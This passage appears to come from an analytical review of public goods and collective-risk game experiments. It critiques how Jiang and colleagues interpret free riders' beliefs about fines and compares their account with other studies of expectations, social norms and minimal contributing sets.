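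| What mainly drives players as the fine becomes likelier | Where the zeros go | What happens to the maximum of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the fine as cheaply as possible | 1 | No reason to fall |
| Giving just enough for the target | 3 | Becomes rare |
| Preferring the middle option | 2 | Falls, though groups end up short |
| Having fewer gaps to fill | 1 | Falls by about a third at most |
| Evening out their own payments | 1, from players who still give 4 in other rounds | Falls slightly |
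| Treating 1 as the accepted amount | 1 | Falls even in groups that are behind |
| Copying other members | Whatever was common early in the group | Differs from group to group |

The limit of about a third comes from the size of the gaps. A player who gives 0 leaves the group 3 units short, and it takes three players giving 4 to cover that. If she gives 1, the group is 2 units short and needs two such players.

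If players look for the least sufficient contribution, those in this game who care only about the fine would give 1 unit, which is enough to avoid the fine. Those who want the group to succeed and trust the others would give 3, which is enough for the target. Peaks at both 1 and 3 would be good evidence that both kinds of player were among those who gave 1 in Wenzhou.

Some rows of the table differ only in who gives less and when. To tell a player who fills gaps from one who treats 1 as the accepted amount, a researcher would need to know whether the group was behind when the player cut her contribution. To spot players who even out their payments, the researcher would need each person's ten choices. Jiang and colleagues could check both in the records they already have.

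### What free riders expected

The one belief that Jiang and colleagues did measure is whether players who had just given 0 expected a fine. These are the answers for groups of five:

| Punishment risk | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of 0 | 126 | 97 | 86 | 18 | 4 |
| Player expected a fine | 16 | 21 | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Share who expected a fine | 13% | 22% | 22% | 33% | 75% |
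| Share the computer fined | 23% | 35% | 50% | 89% | 100% |

Jiang and colleagues find that the share of players who expected a fine was lower than the announced risk at every level of risk. They conclude that players irrationally underestimated the danger, and use this to explain why fines worked well only when they were very likely.

One problem is that only players who had just given 0 were asked the question. Players who think a fine is likely have a reason to give 1, so the answers come from the people most likely to be optimistic. If there were 400 choices at each punishment risk, as the published averages suggest, the 67 answers of "no" at a risk of 0.6 are 17 percent of the choices at that risk, and the 12 at a risk of 0.8 are 3 percent. Everyone else may have judged the risk correctly.

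The other problem is that the question asked for a yes-or-no answer, which is not an estimate of a probability. A player who understands that the risk of a fine is 0.2 or 0.4 should always answer "no", because a fine is less likely than not at either level. The correct share of "yes" answers is therefore 0 percent at both levels, not 20 and 40 percent. By that standard, the 37 players' answers that predicted a fine were too pessimistic.

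When the risk of a fine is above one half, a well-informed player should always answer "yes". However, 78 percent of the answers at a risk of 0.6 were "no", as were 67 percent at 0.8. This is the strongest evidence of optimism, but it rests mainly on the 86 answers at 0.6, because there were only 18 at 0.8 and they could all have come from a handful of players. Even when the fine was certain, one of the four answers was "no".

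Some of this may be wishful thinking. The players had already chosen 0 when they answered, and Jiang and colleagues do not mention any payment for a correct prediction, so the players apparently lost no money by giving the more comfortable answer.

Even a sincere "no" does not fully explain a contribution of 0. A player who answers "no" thinks a fine is less likely than not, but in a group of five, giving 0 is cheaper than giving 1 only if she puts the risk below about 31 percent. A player who put the risk at 40 percent would answer "no" and still expect to lose by giving 0. Players who answered "yes" gave 65 of the 331 zeros, about one in five, and optimism about fines cannot explain those. Some of these players may have given up on the group, and a few may have had no money left to give.

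These figures also don't fully support two of Jiang and colleagues' conclusions. They describe most free riders as not averse to risk, but a player who expects no fine is not knowingly taking much of a risk. Their 2023 abstract says that the underestimation vanishes when fines are high enough. At a risk of 0.8, almost no free riders remained, but two thirds of those who did still expected to escape a fine. The largest gap in the table between the announced risk and the share of "yes" answers is also at 0.8, although Jiang and colleagues place it at about 0.6. They may have averaged over players instead of pooling all answers.

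None of this tests the claim about generous players, because Jiang and colleagues did not ask players who gave 1 or 2 about their expectations for the fine or the target.

### Expectations of what others will give

Other researchers have asked every player about their beliefs and paid for accurate answers. In Fischbacher and Gächter's *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), 140 students in Zurich played ten rounds of a linear game in groups of four, with new groups every round. In each round, players also estimated the average contribution of the other three. An exact estimate earned 3 extra points, and one off by one or two tokens earned less. The students also filled in the contribution table from the 2001 experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, so the researchers could predict how much each student would contribute if her estimate was right.

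Players changed their expectations gradually. Their estimate for a round was close to

0.57 × their previous estimate + 0.42 × what the others had just given,

plus a small constant. A player who had expected 10 tokens and then saw the others give 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round.

Players contributed an amount between the one in their own table and the one they expected from others. After leaving out the tenth of players whose tables fitted no clear pattern, Fischbacher and Gächter estimated a weight of 0.44 on the table and 0.55 on the expectation. Expectations had more weight in the first five rounds than in the last five.

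But giving started to decline because most people gave less than they expected others to give, not because their expectations fell. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who updated their expectations as the real players had but always gave exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed at the initial 8 tokens. The average table implied a contribution of about 1 token plus 0.43 for each token others gave on average. If everyone follows that rule and expects others to give what they gave in the last round, contributions fall from 8 to 4.4 and then to 2.8.

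The same ordering appears in *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Participants gave less than they expected others to give, and expected others to give less than they thought was right.

In these linear games, people who expect more from others give more, and Kurzban (2001) notes that several earlier experiments had found the same link. It is often unclear whether the expectation causes the giving, because a generous person may assume that others are like her. The contribution table avoids this problem. The account of Jiang and colleagues requires the opposite response, with generous players giving less because they expect more from others. Both responses are possible because only the collective-risk game has a target beyond which extra units are worthless. This difference also means that results from linear games cannot confirm their account.

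### Expectations in a collective-risk game

Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, elicited players' beliefs in a collective-risk game. The 286 participants, who lived in Spain, played online once a day for 28 days in groups of six that changed daily. Each player received 100 points a day, and a group had to contribute 300 points in total to protect the points its members kept, so the equal share was 50. If a group fell short, the probability of losing those points was 0.9 on half of the days and 0.6 on the other half.

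Every day, players guessed how much the others would give and how much the others thought was right to give, and they earned money for accurate guesses. Higher guesses of either kind went with higher contributions. On eight of the days, players also said how much they would give in four situations, which differed in how much most of the group gave and how much most of the group thought everyone should give.

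| | Most others think less than 50 is right | Most others think at least 50 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Most others give less than 50 | 33.9 | 48.7 |
| Most others give at least 50 | 43.6 | 51.7 |

Other people's opinions changed contributions more than their behaviour did, although opinions don't affect anyone's earnings. This is some evidence that a fine can work by changing what players think others approve of, but it is indirect because the game had no fine.

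Participants differed in how they responded to expectations. About 37 percent did not respond, and roughly the same share gave more when they expected more giving, more approval of giving, or both. The remaining 26.5 percent gave less when others gave more, as generous players do in the 2023 account by Jiang and colleagues. A quarter of players would be enough to produce a visible fall in maximal contributions. But free riders exploiting others' generosity would also give less when others gave more, so this response does not identify altruists.

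On the last day, players could punish one another once. They punished contributions below 50 points with an average intensity of 6.2, contributions of exactly 50 with 2.3, and higher contributions with 2.0. They also expected roughly this pattern. Players thus agreed that the equal share was enough and that giving more offered almost no extra protection from punishment. The rules did not set this threshold, so an equal share can become the accepted minimum without a fine on zero contributions. But 50 points was also the midpoint between 0 and 100, so we cannot tell from this game either whether players favored the equal share or the middle option.

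Gavrilets and colleagues used data from this experiment, a later one with the same design and two games about a shared resource to estimate how much weight people give to different considerations. In their model, a choice is a weighted average of the most profitable action, the player's own view of what is right, what she thinks others consider right and what she expects them to do. Personal views of what is right tended to have the largest weight and money the smallest. This is evidence against the idea that players calculate the smallest contribution that will suffice. But in a collective-risk game, giving the equal share is often both the most profitable choice and the one people think is right, which makes the two motives hard to tell apart. In the model, people can also shift their view of what is right towards what they have just done. The Wenzhou players answered after choosing, so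 a similar shift could have affected their answers about the fine.

### Rules can change expectations

A fine that everyone knows about may affect a player both through her own risk of being fined and through what she expects from the others. Wolff showed in *What are the equilibria in linear public-good experiments?* that expectations can matter a great deal even in a linear game. He asked participants questions like those in the contribution table, then calculated which outcomes would be stable in every group he could form from them, meaning that each member contributed what she wanted to, given the others' contributions.

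Of the possible groups of three players, 38 percent had more than one stable outcome. In 21 percent, the same three people could settle on giving nothing or on giving at least 80 percent of their money, depending on what they expected of one another. A standard model in which people dislike unequal earnings predicts more than one stable outcome in only 6 percent of groups.

The experiment reported in *Collective Action* also gives direct evidence that a change in payoffs alters expectations. When a successful joint action paid better, more people cooperated, and participants raised their estimates of how many others would cooperate. A higher chance of being fined could have the same effect. A player in Wenzhou who would never have given 0 could still conclude from the announced risk that others would now contribute, and so give 1 instead of 2.

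### Expecting to reach the target

In *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games*, Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2024) found that confidence and high contributions went together, which should not happen if generous players give less because they expect success. The 288 participants played in groups of six for ten rounds and could give 0, 150 (the equal share) or 300 units each round. A group that missed its target lost half of its remaining money on average, and there were no fines. In some groups, the loss fell more heavily on members who had kept less.

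After the game, participants said how strongly they had believed at the start that the group would reach its target. Those who reported more confidence gave more, especially in the first round. People who said they had been determined to reach the target also gave more, by about 20 units per round for each standard deviation in their answers. Those who had wanted to finish with as much money as possible gave about 20 units less.

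Players answered the questions after learning whether their group had succeeded, which weakens this result. Members of successful groups may remember having been confident. People who gave a lot may also want to describe themselves as determined.

The result does not rule out the account by Jiang and colleagues, because confidence could move both low and high contributors towards the middle. Someone who thinks the group will fail has reason to give 0, and becomes willing to give 150 when she thinks it can succeed. Someone who has been giving 300 to rescue the group can drop to 150 once she is confident. If the first change is more common than the second, confidence will go with higher average contributions even though it makes the largest ones rarer. Mokos and colleagues report the effect on the amount given, so we cannot see whether confident players chose 300 less often. They could check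 this with their data, since they asked every participant about confidence and recorded every choice.

### Naming who has to give

It is easier to expect a group to succeed when everyone knows who will contribute. Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, gave small groups a simpler problem than the one in Wenzhou. Each person could contribute a fixed amount or nothing, and the group received a reward if a certain number of members contributed. Only some groups could talk first.

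The groups that talked worked out how many contributors they needed and named them, forming what van de Kragt and colleagues call a minimal contributing set. These groups always earned the reward, with hardly any waste. Groups that could not talk failed 35 percent of the time, and slightly more than half of those that succeeded had too many contributors, so fewer than a third of the groups that could not talk got the number exactly right.

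van de Kragt and colleagues think that naming the contributors works because each of them knows that the group will fail without her. Contributing is still not the best choice whatever the others do, because her money is wasted if another named member backs out. But every named member is in the same position and can expect the others to see it. People in groups with a named set also reported feeling less at risk.

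Players in Wenzhou could not talk, so a group one unit short in the last round had no way to decide who should give 2. Naming one member would solve this, because she would know that her second unit decided the outcome and the others would know that theirs were not needed.

Giving 1 each is the only arrangement that doesn't require players to settle who gives what, because it includes everybody and treats them all alike. If a group is exactly on course to reach its target, each member's unit in the last round also determines whether it succeeds. A likely fine makes this arrangement easier to trust, since each player can see that the others have a reason to give at least 1. When the fine was certain, groups of five collected only 1.5 percent more than they needed, about as little waste as in the groups that talked. On this view, the fine gave players grounds to believe that the others would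 give 1 unit, and did not need to teach them that 1 unit was enough.

A minimal contributing set can also leave out some players. Four players could agree that two of them give 2 units and the other two give nothing, then swap roles in the next round. If groups could talk, a fine on zeros might end such agreements, reducing both zeros and twos without changing anyone's generosity or beliefs about the others.
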